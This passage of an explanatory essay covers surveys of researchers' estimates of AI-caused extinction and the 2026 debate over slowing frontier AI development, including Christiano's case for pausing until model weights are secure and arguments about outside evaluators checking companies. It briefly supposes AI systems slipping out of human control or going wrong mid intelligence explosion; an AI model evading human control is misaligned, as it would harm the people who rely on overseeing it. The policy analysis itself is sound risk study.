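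AI Impacts found that wording matters here as well. It asked some respondents how likely any advance in AI was to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and their median answer was 5 per cent. It asked others how likely the same outcome was to result from people being unable to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, although the second event is only part of the first. Since adding a detail to the question can double the answer, the survey can't distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 10 per cent one, but it does suggest that many researchers don't regard the risk as negligible.

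None of these sources gives a separate probability that AI causes a catastrophe without superintelligence, which would be zero if premise 1 were true. Carlsmith's estimate is the closest, because his threshold is lower.

### Whether to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports this appeal alongside METR's finding that his own company, Anthropic, was speeding up. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang,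 chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

Christiano goes further and thinks companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. His main reason is that a company might discover in the middle of an intelligence explosion that its models were going wrong and want to stop, but a rival that had stolen the models could carry on. Slowing down now would give companies time to improve their security so that a later stop would be possible.

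Huang had taken a different view of safety in June 2025, telling reporters in Paris that people who want to develop AI safely should do it in the open, not in a "dark room". Openness lets many people find faults, which has worked well for much ordinary software. It works less well when the danger comes from the model's ability, because nobody can recall a model once other people have copies. Huang would also lose chip sales in a slowdown, while Amodei might gain if his rivals slowed down.

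Trump objected that restrictions would "stifle" AI, according to an Associated Press report of September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that his company had decided by itself to delay a model over safety and security concerns. The RAND team also advised against halting AI over an uncertain risk of extinction. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, a six-month delay would mean 3 million more deaths.

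That is also the expected loss from a 0.04 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people. So anyone who puts the risk of extinction at 1 per cent, and thinks six months of extra preparation would cut that risk by a twentieth, should favour the delay even with a loss this large. This conclusion doesn't require believing that superintelligence is close, or even likely.

But the case for a delay depends on it reducing the risk. It might not, if only the more careful companies slowed down and others overtook them, or if the companies spent six months waiting instead of improving their security. An early pause that turned out to be unnecessary could also make governments less willing to support a later one. These are stronger objections to a slowdown than the argument that the danger is too speculative to matter.

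Because the timing is uncertain, Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing dramatic happens in 2027. Security, outside evaluation and agreements about when to stop would be useful in either case, but a permanent ban or an unrestricted race makes sense only for someone confident about the distance.

If several companies agreed to slow down, someone would need to check that they did. Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff access to its offices and researchers similar to an employee's. But Mother Jones notes that such access depends on company policy. Bank examiners, by contrast, don't need a bank's permission to inspect its books.
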